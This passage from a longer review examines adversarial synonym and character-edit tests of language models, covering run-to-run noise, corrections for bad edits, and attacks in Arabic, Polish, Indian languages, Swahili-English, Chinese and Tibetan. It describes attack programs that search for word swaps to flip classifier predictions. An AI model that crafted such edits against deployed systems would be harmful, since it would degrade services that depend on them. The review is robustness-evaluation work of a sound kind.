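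*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often two models changed their verdicts when repeatedly judging the same material. At a temperature of 1, GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict 13.3% of the time and GPT-4.1-mini 13.9%. At zero, the rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. GPT-4.1-mini was inconsistent on only 7 of 29 questions, but on one of them its rate was 50%.

Other studies suggest that close decisions are the main source of this variation. According to *M-GATE* (2026), the variation left at temperature zero occurs on the few items where a model gives two options almost equal probability. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the probabilities vary negligibly between computations for words with a probability close to 0 or 1, but substantially for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A synonym swap is also most likely to change the answer when the decision is close. A tester who runs each version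 once will therefore find many changed answers on questions where the model's answer also varies between runs of the same wording.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compared exact repeats with edited inputs at temperature zero. For GPT-4o-mini, the share of distinct outputs was about 24% when the input stayed the same and 57% when it changed. For Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 9% and 27%. Editing clearly had an effect, but attributing the whole 57% to it would overstate that effect. These figures also count any difference in the text, even between two correct answers in different words, so they don't measure how often the answer itself changed.

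A model's overall score can stay stable while its individual answers change. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) ran the same multiple-choice tests ten times on small and medium-sized models. Each model's total accuracy hardly varied, but the small models answered only about 50% to 80% of the questions consistently, often even at low temperatures.

A tester can reduce this noise by running each text several times and averaging the results. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variation between runs from the variation due to the choice of questions. Averaging reduces only the variation between runs, but this is usually the larger of the two when comparing models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with an accuracy of around 50% must differ by about 11 points to be statistically distinguishable if the tester compares only their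 overall scores. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and averaging over many runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

### Failures that recur

Repeated runs can rule out chance as the cause of a changed answer, but they cannot show that the answer was an error. The clearest evidence of this comes from Cho and colleagues, who tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1-70B and Hermes 2 with 36 editing rules. The models failed 18% of the tests on average. For the rule that replaced words with synonyms, they failed 19% of about 24,000 tests. Cho and colleagues then reran all 99,099 failed tests nine times.

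Only 28% of the tests failed in all ten runs, and 62% failed in at least six. Cho and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not a major concern. That is reasonable if the aim is to find examples of faults, but inconsistency matters more when counting errors, since nearly two fifths of the reported failures occurred in half of the runs or fewer. The figures also leave out tests that passed the first time but would have failed in a later run.

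They also compared these results with their manual check of 967 failures. Of the failures they judged to be real errors, 21% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad edit. This makes sense, because a good model will respond every time to an edit that changes the correct answer. Keeping only the failures that always recur could therefore raise the proportion of false alarms.

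In the manual check, 62% of the sampled failures were real errors, but this is not an estimate for all 99,099 failures. Cho and colleagues read three failures from each combination of rule, task and model, so a rule that the models rarely failed counted as much as one that they failed 80% of the time. Still, a false-alarm rate of 38% is not unusual, since the earlier studies of language programs they collected had rates from 0% to 57%.

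Some of these false alarms came from errors in comparing answers rather than from bad edits. When models answer in their own words, a program has to check whether two answers mean the same thing, and it can get this wrong. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms occurred because the program treated "unknown" and an equivalent reply as different answers. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem if the program can identify which option the model chose.

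### Working out a corrected error rate

None of these three large studies corrects its error rate for both bad edits and run-to-run variation. Kostić and colleagues do not report checking the edits or repeating any runs. Romanou and colleagues checked samples of the edits but ran each text only once. Cho and colleagues read a sample of the failures and reran only the tests that had failed. Both corrections are fairly simple to make on a few hundred questions.

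Suppose a model answers 400 questions correctly in their original wording, and 48 of those answers become wrong after a synonym swap. The raw error rate is 48/400, or 12%. The numbers here and below are invented.

The first step is to remove the questions whose correct answer changed. Readers label all 400 edited questions, following the procedure described earlier for human checks, and find that the stored answer is no longer correct for 40 of them. The model had changed its answer on 20 of these and kept it on the other 20. On the remaining 360 questions, 28 answers became wrong, so the rate falls to 7.8%. Readers have to label the questions on which the model kept its answer too, because bad edits among them also need to come out of the total.

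The second step is to rerun the original wording of the same 360 questions with the same settings. This time the model gets 9 of them (2.5%) wrong. Subtracting this from 7.8% leaves 5.3%.

| | Questions | Answers that became wrong | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited text, all questions | 400 | 48 | 12.0% |
| Edited text, bad edits removed | 360 | 28 | 7.8% |
| Original text, run again | 360 | 9 | 2.5% |
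| Corrected rate | 360 | 19 (28 − 9) | 5.3% |

The repeat run has to use the same 360 questions because the tester selected only questions the model answered correctly the first time. Some of those answers will have been lucky, so the model will tend to do slightly worse on a second run, with or without an edit. The repeat run measures this drop so that the tester can subtract it. The model's inconsistency across all questions, including those it first got wrong, is a different figure that does not fit this comparison.

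The corrected rate is an estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 8.5% if the 9 questions the model got wrong in the repeat run are all different from the 28 it got wrong after the edit. This interval doesn't account for mistakes by the readers. The rate is also a net effect, because a synonym can make a correct answer more likely on some questions, which offsets some of the harm on others. To estimate the change in overall accuracy, the tester would have to repeat both steps for the questions the model first got wrong.

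To identify which 19 of the 28 errors the edits caused, the tester needs to run both versions of each question several times, because the subtraction gives only the total. If the model is right in ten out of ten runs on the original and two out of ten on the edited version, the edit almost certainly made the difference. If it is right in six out of ten runs on one version and five out of ten on the other, its answers were already inconsistent without the edit.

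Even then, the synonym itself may not be the cause. GPT-5 lost nearly as much accuracy from extra spaces around punctuation as from new vocabulary. Before claiming that a model has trouble with synonyms, a tester should therefore also try a trivial edit, such as adding spaces, on the same questions, and subtract the errors from that edit instead of the errors from the repeat run.

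## Running the test in Arabic, Polish, Swahili and Indian languages

In English, a tester can usually replace one noun with another and leave the rest of the sentence alone, though replacing "clothing" with "clothes" in "The clothing was expensive" also requires changing "was" to "were". Such changes are routine in Arabic, Polish and many other languages, because nouns have a grammatical gender and the words around them have to match it, which linguists call agreement.

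### How one synonym can change a whole sentence

Arabic has two words for "house", the masculine *bayt* and the feminine *dār*. The table shows "this beautiful house" with each of them.

| | this | the house | the beautiful |
|---|---|---|---|
| With *bayt* (masculine) | hādhā | al-bayt | al-jamīl |
| With *dār* (feminine) | hādhihi | ad-dār | al-jamīla |

A program that swaps only the noun produces *hādhā ad-dār al-jamīl*, which is wrong in two places. *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Alshahrani, Alshahrani and colleagues, 2024) explains that an Arabic adjective must match its noun in gender, number and definiteness. This is why "beautiful" has its own "the" (*al-*).

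In Polish, the effect can spread through an entire sentence. *Samochód* (masculine) and *auto* (neuter) both mean "car":

| | This | new | car | was | expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With *samochód* (masculine) | Ten | nowy | samochód | był | drogi |
| With *auto* (neuter) | To | nowe | auto | było | drogie |

All five words change, although the meaning stays the same. A filter that limits the share of changed words, such as the one in Adversarial GLUE with its 15% limit, would reject the correct version and could accept the ungrammatical one.

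Polish nouns also change their endings according to their role in the sentence (their case). "I'm looking for a car" is *Szukam samochodu*. A program that replaces *samochodu* with *auto*, the dictionary form of another word for "car", makes a grammatical error, because the verb requires *auta*. Replacing a verb can also require changing the noun. *Używam kremu* and *Stosuję krem* both mean "I use the cream", but the two verbs take different cases, so the word for "cream" has a different ending in each. Adjectives are easier to replace, since the noun stays the same and the new adjective only needs the same form as the old one.

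Masked language models avoid many of these errors because they use the surrounding words, but those words also restrict what they suggest. Wada, Baldwin and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Lexical Substitution with Decontextualised Embeddings*, give the example "with an increase in". Because of "an", models tend to suggest words that begin with a vowel rather than "hike" or "boost". The problem is worse in languages with grammatical gender. In the Polish sentence above, *nowy* and *był* are both masculine, so a model filling the gap will favour masculine nouns. It is more likely to suggest *telefon* ("phone"), which fits the grammar but changes the meaning, than *auto*, which keeps the meaning but breaks the gender agreement.

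Wada and colleagues reduce this bias by comparing the original word's embedding in the sentence with each candidate's average embedding across 300 other sentences. This finds better substitutes, but the tester still has to correct grammatical agreement. The method also depends on a good model for the language. Even in English, a multilingual version of BERT scored 12.4 on finding acceptable substitutes, compared with 21.1 for the English version. Testers may have to use a multilingual model for languages that lack a good model of their own.

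*Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (2019) addresses a related problem, how to swap words for men and women in languages such as Spanish. Replacing only the noun in *el actor famoso* ("the famous actor") gives the ungrammatical *el actriz famoso*, so the paper's method also changes the words that agree with the noun, giving *la actriz famosa* ("the famous actress"). A large language model can also do this by rewriting the whole sentence, but the tester then has to check that it changed nothing else. Grammar checkers will probably miss some mistakes, since the English one that Chiang and Lee tested missed most wrong verb forms.

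### What wrong endings do on their own

If a one-word swap breaks agreement and the prediction changes, the tester can't tell whether the synonym or the grammatical error caused the change. Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020) showed in *It's Morphin' Time!* that grammatical changes alone can alter a prediction. Their program, Morpheus, changes only the inflections of words and searches for the forms that most harm the model's performance. When it changed "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" to "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?", the model's answer went from "2018" to "no answer".

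One version of BERT scored 81.2 on answerable questions before the changes and 57.5 after them. Wrong endings chosen at random, without a search, still lowered the score to 74.1.

Readers mostly thought that the meaning had survived. Tan and colleagues took 130 questions and 130 news sentences whose edits had badly damaged a model's output, and had three crowd workers compare each one with its original. In at least 92% of answers, the workers rated it "somewhat likely" or better that the two meant the same thing. A separate group of native US speakers gave such ratings less often, in 84% of answers for the questions and 89% for the news sentences. Both groups could see the original, which makes a garbled sentence easier to interpret.

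This result may not hold in languages that rely more on word endings to show who did what. English mainly uses word order for this. In Polish, *Pies goni kota* means "The dog is chasing the cat", while *Psa goni kot* means "The cat is chasing the dog". The words are in the same order and only the noun endings differ. A program that changes endings freely in Polish could therefore reverse the meaning.

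A tester can separate the effect of the synonym from the effect of broken agreement by making two edited versions of each text. One has the synonym with all the agreement corrected, and the other has the original words with an agreement error added. If the model fails about as often on the second version as on one-word swaps with uncorrected agreement, the agreement errors probably explain most of the failures on those swaps.

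### Synonyms in Arabic hotel reviews

Alshahrani and colleagues describe their work as the first study of word-level attacks in Arabic. They used 1,000 hotel reviews, mostly in Modern Standard Arabic, and 1,000 social media posts in dialect. Their program ranks the words by importance, as TextFooler does, and uses AraBERT, an Arabic version of BERT, to generate up to 50 replacements for each. It rejects replacements that are a different part of speech or that bring the whole text's similarity to the original below 0.80.

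They attacked AraBERT and two simpler networks:

| Model | Predictions changed, reviews | Predictions changed, posts | "Accuracy", reviews | "Accuracy", posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordCNN | 50% | 30% | 32.1 → 32.1 | 45.2 → 39.3 |
| WordLSTM | 51% | 25% | 34.8 → 33.9 | 47.5 → 41.7 |
| AraBERT | 51% | 26% | 88.6 → 73.9 | 90.6 → 63.6 |

They conclude from the last two columns that AraBERT is the most vulnerable. But their "accuracy" is the average of the model's prediction scores, not the share of correct answers. WordCNN classified 75% of test reviews correctly, yet its "accuracy" before the attack is 32.1. The simpler networks apparently gave even their chosen answers low scores, so those scores could not fall far. The share of changed predictions is a better measure, and it was almost the same for all three models. It is still not an error rate, because it includes texts that the model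 had classified wrongly before the attack.

Alshahrani and colleagues print four edited texts, which suggest that many of the changed predictions were false alarms. The reviews can be labelled Poor, Fair, Good or Excellent. In one review, the program replaced "exceptional" with "excellent", and the prediction went from Excellent to Good, which looks like a real error. In another, it replaced "good" with "excellent", and the prediction went from Good to Excellent. That new prediction fits the edited text, because the program had replaced the name of one label with the name of another.

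The two printed posts have similar problems. In one, "May God have mercy on Nadine", which Arabic speakers normally say of someone who has died, became "May God protect Nadine". The prediction changed from negative to positive, which is reasonable if the message no longer offers condolences. In the other, a wish for God to make the good days last became a statement that God is always there.

Four native speakers, two of them with degrees in Arabic, rated 150 of the edited hotel reviews. They rated the grammar of the original and edited reviews separately, without knowing which were which. The edited reviews' grammar scores were 94.5% to 98% of the originals', depending on the model attacked. Errors in grammatical agreement were therefore probably uncommon, as expected when a masked language model supplies the words. The two raters with Arabic degrees gave the WordCNN edits lower grammar scores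 than the other two did (92% against 99%), but the groups differed by at most one point for the other two models.

The raters scored how similar in meaning each pair was, from 1 to 5. The average was about 4.4, which Alshahrani and colleagues report as 86.5% to 88.5%. As with TextFooler, asking about similarity produced a high score. A review that begins "Excellent" is very similar to one that begins "Good", but in this task the difference can decide the label. Nobody labelled the edited reviews or rated the dialect posts, where AraBERT's score fell the most.

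In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) report the 26.93% drop in AraBERT's average score on the posts as a drop in accuracy. They also describe another study in which the method of choosing words affected accuracy far more than the model did. Simple substitutions lowered AraBERT's accuracy by 7% and that of CAMeLBERT, another Arabic model, by 10%. Substitutions guided by the models' internal calculations lowered accuracy by 37% and 36% respectively.

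Alajmi and colleagues attacked five models that classify Arabic tweets as positive or negative. Changing conjunctions lowered accuracy by up to 58%, and paraphrasing lowered it by 76% on average. Such a fall would leave even a model with a perfect score at 24%, while guessing between two labels should score about 50%. Models that simply failed to understand the paraphrases should not do that badly. The method probably either favoured paraphrases that changed the prediction or produced many that reversed the sentiment.

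The largest fall, up to 92%, came from adding diacritics, the marks that show short vowels. Arabic writers usually leave them out, and the tweets had none. Correct marks would not change the meaning, but a wrong mark may, because different vowels can turn one Arabic word into another.

### Twelve Indian languages and the size of the dictionary

Ghosh, Dabre and Bhattacharyya (2024), in *Are Language Models Agnostic to Linguistically Grounded Perturbations?*, ran a synonym test in twelve languages. They took synonyms from IndoWordNet, a family of dictionaries modelled on WordNet, and used them to attack IndicBERTv2, a model trained on Indian languages. On sentiment classification, the model's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 16.0% in Hindi but only from 93.9% to 77.1% in Malayalam. They conclude that Hindi seems the most vulnerable language, and they find the Dravidian languages (Kannada, Malayalam,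 Tamil and Telugu) the most robust.

However, the program had an average of 10.8 synonyms to try per word in Hindi and 1.9 in Malayalam. The table orders all twelve languages by number of available synonyms.

| Language | Synonyms per word | Accuracy, before → after | Fall in points | Queries per changed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 1.1 | 94.8 → 79.1 | 15.7 | 175 |
| Telugu | 1.6 | 94.7 → 67.3 | 27.4 | 120 |
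| Malayalam | 1.9 | 93.9 → 77.1 | 16.8 | 177 |
| Bengali | 2.1 | 95.4 → 51.3 | 44.1 | 92 |
| Marathi | 2.5 | 94.6 → 56.9 | 37.7 | 107 |
| Bodo | 3.0 | 85.6 → 26.2 | 59.4 | 65 |
| Kannada | 3.2 | 93.7 → 62.4 | 31.3 | 143 |
| Assamese | 3.4 | 92.9 → 41.5 | 51.4 | 99 |
| Punjabi | 3.9 | 94.9 → 31.8 | 63.1 | 97 |
| Odia | 3.9 | 93.0 → 26.5 | 66.5 | 75 |
| Gujarati | 6.0 | 94.1 → 26.9 | 67.2 | 105 |
| Hindi | 10.8 | 95.5 → 16.0 | 79.5 | 124 |

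The fall closely follows the number of synonyms, with a rank correlation of 0.93. In the study's other two tasks, when the program edited the first sentence of each pair, the correlation was 0.92 for recognising paraphrases and 0.88 for entailment.

This is to be expected from a search, and the last column of the table roughly adjusts for it. In Hindi, the program submitted an average of 98.5 edited texts per review and turned a correct prediction into a wrong one on 79.5% of reviews, or once every 124 queries. In Telugu, it did so once every 120 queries. By this measure, predictions in the two languages are almost equally vulnerable, although accuracy fell by 80 points in Hindi and 27 in Telugu.

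The allowance is rough because the program tries the most important words first, so its early queries are more likely to succeed than its later ones. This may make Hindi look more robust than it is.

The number of synonyms does not fully explain the differences between languages. Bodo, Kannada and Assamese have similar numbers, but accuracy fell by 59 points in Bodo, 31 in Kannada and 51 in Assamese. Changing a prediction also took more queries in three of the four Dravidian languages than in any of the other languages. IndicBERTv2 may handle these languages better, or the synonyms may be of a different quality. Nobody checked the synonym edits by hand, so some of the fall in every language could come from edits that changed the correct answer. Hindi's long lists probably include many synonyms for the wrong sense of a word.

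Inflection may be one reason for the short lists in Dravidian languages, whose words often carry several endings. A dictionary lists the basic form, so a program that looks up words as they appear in a text will often find nothing. Ghosh and colleagues say they lacked the resources to test inflected forms, so the program probably also inserted synonyms in their dictionary form.

A comparison between languages is therefore fair only if the program has similar opportunities to replace words in each. A tester could allow the same small number of checked synonyms for every word and replace only words that have at least that many. The tester should also report the share of texts in which the program found anything to replace. Without these precautions, a model can appear more robust in one language because that language's dictionary is smaller.

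### Edits to sounds and letters

Ghosh and colleagues' main experiments changed single characters. Sound-based edits replace a letter with one for a similar sound, such as *ka* with *kha* or a short vowel with a long one. Spelling-based edits replace a letter with a similar-looking character, or reverse the order of letters that are written joined. For comparison, they also replaced letters at random. In a Gujarati sentence about drinking warm water with lemon, a spelling-based edit replaced a letter in the word for "warm" with the numeral 2, which looks almost the same. The model then no longer classified the sentence as a paraphrase of its partner.

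The number of candidates mattered here too. In all twelve languages, random edits offered the most candidates per word and lowered IndicBERTv2's sentiment accuracy the most, followed by sound-based and then spelling-based edits. Ghosh and colleagues partly attribute the differences between edit types to the number of candidates, but they do not apply the same reasoning to the differences between languages in the synonym test.

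Sound-based edits had 2.7 candidates per word in Hindi and 4.1 in Malayalam, a much smaller imbalance than for synonyms and in the opposite direction. They lowered accuracy to 29.0% in Hindi and 34.8% in Malayalam, a gap of 6 points, compared with 61 points for synonyms.

Accuracy alone can make a model look robust when the program has changed almost no words, as happened in Tamil. One kind of sound-based edit adds or removes the puff of breath that distinguishes *kha* from *ka*. It reduced accuracy from 95.8% to 36.9% in Hindi, but only from 94.8% to 94.6% in Tamil. Tamil script does not have separate letters for the two kinds of consonant, so the program changed just 0.2% of the words.

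People checked the character edits but not the synonym edits. Three native speakers of Hindi and three of Bengali judged the sentiment of 50 sentences per language. The table compares the accuracy of their majority judgment with the model's accuracy on the full test set.

| Edit | Hindi: people, original → edited | Hindi: model, edited | Bengali: people, original → edited | Bengali: model, edited |
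|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar sound | 94% → 90% | 29.0% | 91% → 82% | 25.6% |
| Similar shape | 98% → 86% | 34.3% | 94% → 80% | 43.7% |
| Random | 94% → 86% | 19.8% | 98% → 68% | 18.5% |

People did much better than the model on every kind of edit, so most of the model's errors here probably show a weakness in the model. But some edits also misled people, especially random ones in Bengali. The comparison is least direct for the sound-based edits, because people listened to recordings of them while the model received them as text. With only 50 sentences per language, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

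### Choosing the words with a small model in Polish

Searching for words to edit separately on every large model takes a lot of computation, so Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, use a small Polish model to choose the words. They train it on the task, estimate how much each word contributed to its predictions, and edit up to ten of the most important words. They then give the original and edited texts to the large models.

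This also reduces the bias from searching for edits that make the tested model fail, and it makes the large models easier to compare because they all receive the same edited texts. But the program still targets important words, which makes false alarms more likely. Chrabąszcz and colleagues acknowledge that editing such words could make parts of a text unintelligible.

The replacements came from Słowosieć, the Polish counterpart of WordNet. It lists adjectives by gender, so a program can replace *sympatyczny* ("nice", masculine) with *miły* ("pleasant") and the feminine *sympatyczna* with *miła*. Chrabąszcz and colleagues do not describe adjusting the words around a replaced noun. They also replaced words with non-synonyms, including broader terms and names of parts. Replacing "car" with "vehicle" may preserve the meaning, but replacing it with "wheel" usually changes it.

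Each cell in the table gives a model's accuracy on the original texts, followed by the attack success rate of the Słowosieć edits.

| Task | Bielik 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive clauses in contracts | 54%, 18.2% | 54%, 2.2% | 45%, 23.9% |
| Product reviews, rated 1 to 5 | 50%, 14.5% | 49%, 10.3% | 47%, 22.1% |
| Cyberbullying | 65%, 17.3% | 82%, 5.6% | 87%, 6.2% |
| Reviews of hotels and doctors | 40%, 24.2% | 68%, 1.6% | 69%, 1.3% |
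| Reviews of products and universities | 33%, 30.7% | 66%, 3.4% | 67%, 7.0% |

Several of these rates are weak evidence about synonyms because the models could hardly do the task. The contract task has two labels, so Llama's accuracy of 45% is no better than guessing. Many of its correct answers must have been lucky guesses, and almost any edit could change them. Leaving out the diacritics, as some Polish speakers do when typing, changed 21.9% of its correct answers, nearly as many as the Słowosieć edits did (23.9%). Mistral did little better than guessing on the same task, but its answers hardly ever changed. A model that gives nearly every clause the same label would produce this result, so a low success rate here is not evidence of robustness.

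Dropping a diacritic can also change a word's meaning in Polish. Without its mark, *kąt* ("angle") becomes *kat* ("executioner"). Spelling mistakes can do the same, since *morze* ("sea") and *może* ("maybe") sound alike.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues treat a success rate above 5% as a warning. By that standard, the Słowosieć edits revealed a weakness in Bielik on all five tasks, in Llama on four and in Mistral on two. But they report no human check of the edits, and a small share of bad ones could push a sound model over the threshold. One edit they print does seem fair. In "the client accepts these terms and conditions", the program replaced *niniejszy* ("the present") with *następujący* ("the following"). Both adjectives agree with the masculine noun, and the edit makes the clause no more or less abusive, but the prediction changed.

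### Reversed sentiment in messages mixing Swahili and English

Many people mix languages within a message, so a program that looks words up in a single dictionary will miss some words. In *Reasoning Beyond Labels*, Ochieng, Thieme and colleagues (2025) studied WhatsApp messages from health groups for young people in Nairobi, who combined Swahili, English and Sheng, a local slang. The researchers had GPT-4 reverse the sentiment of 1,547 messages while keeping the rest of the meaning, rather than swap synonyms. The correct answer should therefore change, as it usually should in an antonym test.

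Some reversals changed only one word. For example, *Napenda wazo lako* ("I like your idea") became *Sipendi wazo lako* ("I dislike your idea"). Swahili expresses the subject and the negation inside the verb, so a program that looks for a separate word for "not" would not find one.

GPT-4 often changed the language along with the sentiment. It replaced slang and shorthand with Standard Swahili, or translated parts of a message into English. In one message, the writer said in Swahili that they were coughing a lot and had chest pains. GPT-4 removed the symptoms and wrote that part in English. If a model's prediction changes after such an edit, the change of language could be the cause. GPT-4 also tended to make negative messages too harsh.

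Six people and a GPT-4 judge rated 50 of the rewritten messages, giving each a yes or no on four questions:

| Question | People: yes | GPT-4 judge: yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is it fluent? | 89% | 100% |
| Does it sound natural? | 68% | 97% |
| Is the sentiment clearly reversed? | 79% | 98% |
| Is the rest of the meaning the same? | 78% | 58% |

The judge was more lenient than people on the first three questions and stricter on the fourth, which was about meaning. (The paper's text describes people as stricter on meaning too, which contradicts its table.) The judge may have counted the reversed sentiment as a change of meaning, although it was instructed not to.

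The third question matters most for the test. People rated about a fifth of the rewrites as not clearly reversing the sentiment, so a model that kept its original answer on those could have been right. A tester who relied on the judge would have estimated that share at 2%.

This also casts doubt on the models' scores. GPT-4-Turbo and another version of GPT-4 scored 0.98 out of 1 on the rewritten messages, measured against the sentiment GPT-4 had been told to produce. The two models matched the intended label more often than people judged the reversal to be clear. They may have detected sentiment that people missed, or they may share the tendencies of the model that wrote the messages.

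Some other models scored much lower, mainly because of missing answers, which the score counts as failures, rather than misread sentiment. Gemma 3-27B fell from 0.94 on the original messages to 0.47 on the rewritten ones, but it returned a valid label for only 47.6% of the rewritten messages. It scored 0.98 on the messages it labelled, the same as GPT-4. Mistral 7B also labelled 47.6% of the messages, and OpenChat 3.5 labelled 47.4%. The wording is unlikely to have made three different models stop at almost the same point, so a technical fault in the experiment is a more likely cause.

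## Running the test in Chinese and Tibetan

Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program has to decide where the words are before it can replace one. The characters 乒乓球拍卖完了, for example, allow two divisions:

| Division | Word by word | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 乒乓球拍 / 卖 / 完了 | table-tennis bat / sell / finished | The table tennis bats have sold out. |
| 乒乓球 / 拍卖 / 完了 | table-tennis ball / auction / finished | The table tennis balls have all been auctioned. |

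A shop that writes 乒乓球拍卖完了 almost certainly means that the table tennis bats have sold out, with 卖 ("sell") as a separate word. A program that divides the sentence this way can replace 卖 with its synonym 售 without changing the meaning. A program that treats 拍卖 ("auction") as one word may replace it with 出售 ("sell"). This removes 拍, the last character of the word for "bat", so the new sentence, 乒乓球出售完了, means that the balls have sold out. A filter that compares only the replaced word with its replacement could accept both edits.

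A Chinese word can have several characters, so replacing one character can destroy the word. For example, 马上 ("immediately") consists of the characters for "horse" and "on", and replacing the first with a synonym for "horse" would lose the meaning "immediately". In *Expanding Scope*, Liu, Cai and Qi (2023) therefore divide each text into words with a program called Jieba before editing it. They generate replacements with XLM-RoBERTa, a masked language model that can suggest words of several characters, because other popular models suggest only one character at a time.

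Tibetan has a similar problem. A mark called a tsheg separates syllables, but nothing separates words, which can have one or more syllables. The word *me mda'* ("gun") consists of "fire" and "arrow". If the syllable for "arrow" is replaced with the one for "bow", the result is no longer the word for a gun.

### Edits that the reader has to undo

Many people type Chinese by entering a word's pronunciation in Latin letters, known as pinyin, and picking the characters from a list. They often pick a wrong character with the right sound. Characters that look alike are also easy to confuse. Liu and colleagues imitate both mistakes, alongside ordinary synonym swaps:

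| Edit | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 糟糕 ("terrible") | 下乘 ("mediocre") |
| Same sound | 不好 (*bù hǎo*, "not good") | 部好 (*bù hǎo*, "department good") |
| Similar shape | 没吃 ("haven't eaten") | 投吃 ("throw eat") |

A synonym has to preserve the meaning by itself, but the other two edits preserve it only if the reader notices that the text makes no sense as written and works out the original. They are misspellings, like the sound-based edits in Hindi and Bengali.

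A same-sound edit can fail if the program uses the wrong pronunciation. The character 行 is *xíng* when it means "travel" but *háng* in 银行 ("bank"), so replacing it with 形 (*xíng*) in 银行 gives the reader no useful clue to the original character. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this sometimes happens.

People do reverse such edits. In *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems*, Huang and Chen (2024) asked three people to restore edited Chinese sentences and measured the result with Word Mover's Distance, which is 0 for identical texts and grows as the words' embeddings move apart.

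| Program | Distance from original, edited | Distance from original, restored |
|---|---|---|
| WordChange | 0.528 | 0.084 |
| GreedyAttack | 0.526 | 0.163 |
| Huang and Chen's program | 0.507 | 0.179 |

The three programs moved the texts about equally far from the originals, but readers got much closer to the originals when restoring WordChange's edits. Huang and Chen's edits are harder to undo. For example, their program can replace 幼稚 ("naive") with 拿衣服 ("take clothes") because the Chinese phrase sounds a little like the English word "naive". An edited text's distance from the original is therefore a poor guide to whether readers can recover the original. The distances after restoration don't show how many sentences readers restored exactly, or whether they recovered the label.

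### English attacks adapted to Chinese

Liu and colleagues attacked two classifiers, one for shopping reviews and one for news. They call the news task entailment, but its labels are topics, such as sport and finance. The synonyms came from HowNet, the sememe database described earlier, and the program could use the five most similar words. It rejected edits that a multilingual sentence encoder scored below 0.9 for similarity to the original. Four volunteers then rated 30 edited texts per method from 1 to 5 for fluency and for how well the original label still fitted.

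| Method | Attack success, reviews | Label fit / fluency, reviews | Attack success, news | Label fit / fluency, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HowNet synonyms | 56.5% | 2.94 / 2.69 | 75.0% | 3.10 / 3.07 |
| Masked language model | 48.0% | 3.41 / 3.70 | 75.8% | 3.20 / 3.90 |
| Same sound | 49.6% | 4.44 / 4.31 | 86.2% | 4.43 / 3.57 |
| Similar shape | 31.0% | 3.75 / 3.31 | 59.8% | 3.90 / 3.73 |
| All four combined | 87.5% | 3.13 / 2.94 | 98.0% | 2.97 / 3.43 |

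On reviews, the HowNet edits scored lowest on both questions, even though only they used a dictionary of meanings. On news, they were the least fluent, but the combined method scored slightly lower than they did on label fit. Liu and colleagues explain that the classifiers handled common synonyms well, so the successful attacks tended to use distant ones. The same selection effect made bad swaps common in English.

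Their printed examples include both real errors and likely false alarms. In a review that reads "The color of the screen is very terrible, do not recommend purchase", the HowNet edit changed "terrible" to "mediocre", and the prediction went from negative to positive. The advice not to buy is still there, so the classifier was wrong. But in a news item about the Volvo China Open, the masked language model replaced the word for an open tournament with one for a show, and the prediction went from sport to entertainment, which fits the edited text.

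Another edit changed 没有Wi-Fi ("no Wi-Fi") to 使用Wi-Fi ("use Wi-Fi") in a hotel review. The English translation beneath the edited text still reads "There is no WiFi", so someone who relied on it would miss the change. The review is probably still negative, though, because the guest also complains about the sockets.

The similarity filter also suits some edits better than others. On reviews, it cut the success rate of same-sound edits from 74.1% to 49.6%. A filter that compares meanings may reject "department good" even though readers would easily understand it. On news, it made almost no difference to any method, although the programs changed more than a third of the words. The filter either accepted nearly everything or was not working as intended.

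### SemAttack and its readers

SemAttack, a program by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *SemAttack*, combines misspellings, WordNet synonyms and words that BERT represents similarly in context. It uses the tested model's internal calculations to choose among them. Against a Chinese BERT model that sorted news into 14 categories, its success rates were:

- 96.6% with characters of similar sound or shape
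- 15.6% with WordNet synonyms
- 95.0% with BERT's neighbours
- 99.0% with all three

The figure for synonyms may be low partly because the program had few candidates, since it replaces small units of text and many single characters are not words. Even so, the 99.0% depends very little on dictionary synonyms.

In one successful edit, the program replaced 什么 ("what") with 甚么, and the prediction changed from education to entertainment. 甚么 is a variant spelling of the same word, so this is as clear an error as the one with "organized" and "organised" in English.

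Wang and colleagues had five people rate the language quality of each of 100 edited news texts. SemAttack's texts averaged 3.85 out of 5, and those from HotFlip, an older program that can replace a word with any other in its vocabulary, averaged 3.77. With 500 ratings for each program, a gap this small could easily be due to chance. Good language also doesn't establish that a text's original label is still correct after the edit.

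In a second, more useful check, readers saw 50 original and 50 edited news texts in mixed order and chose between the correct label and the wrong label the attack had aimed for. They chose correctly 94.0% of the time on the originals and 93.7% on the edited texts. If the edits had made many texts meaningless, readers would have had to guess and the second figure would have been much lower, so most of the model's errors on these texts were probably real mistakes. However, choosing between two labels is easier than choosing among 14. The result also combines misspellings with other swaps, so it does not show that the swaps based on meaning preserved the texts' meaning as well as the misspellings did.

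### Tibetan syllables

In *Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!*, Cao, Dawa and colleagues (2023) replaced Tibetan syllables with others that have similar embeddings. Their program, TSAttacker, accepts a replacement if the angle between its embedding and the original syllable's is at most 45°. They tested two versions of CINO, a model for minority languages in China, on news titles, full news articles and sentiment.

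The reported success rates range from 64% to 76%, but they appear to include texts that the model had classified wrongly before the attack. On sentiment, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 74.3% to 51.9%, a drop of 22.4 points, while the reported success rate was 63.8%. Let *r* be the percentage of texts that went from right to wrong and *w* the percentage that went from wrong to right. With only two labels, every changed prediction belongs to one of these groups, so:

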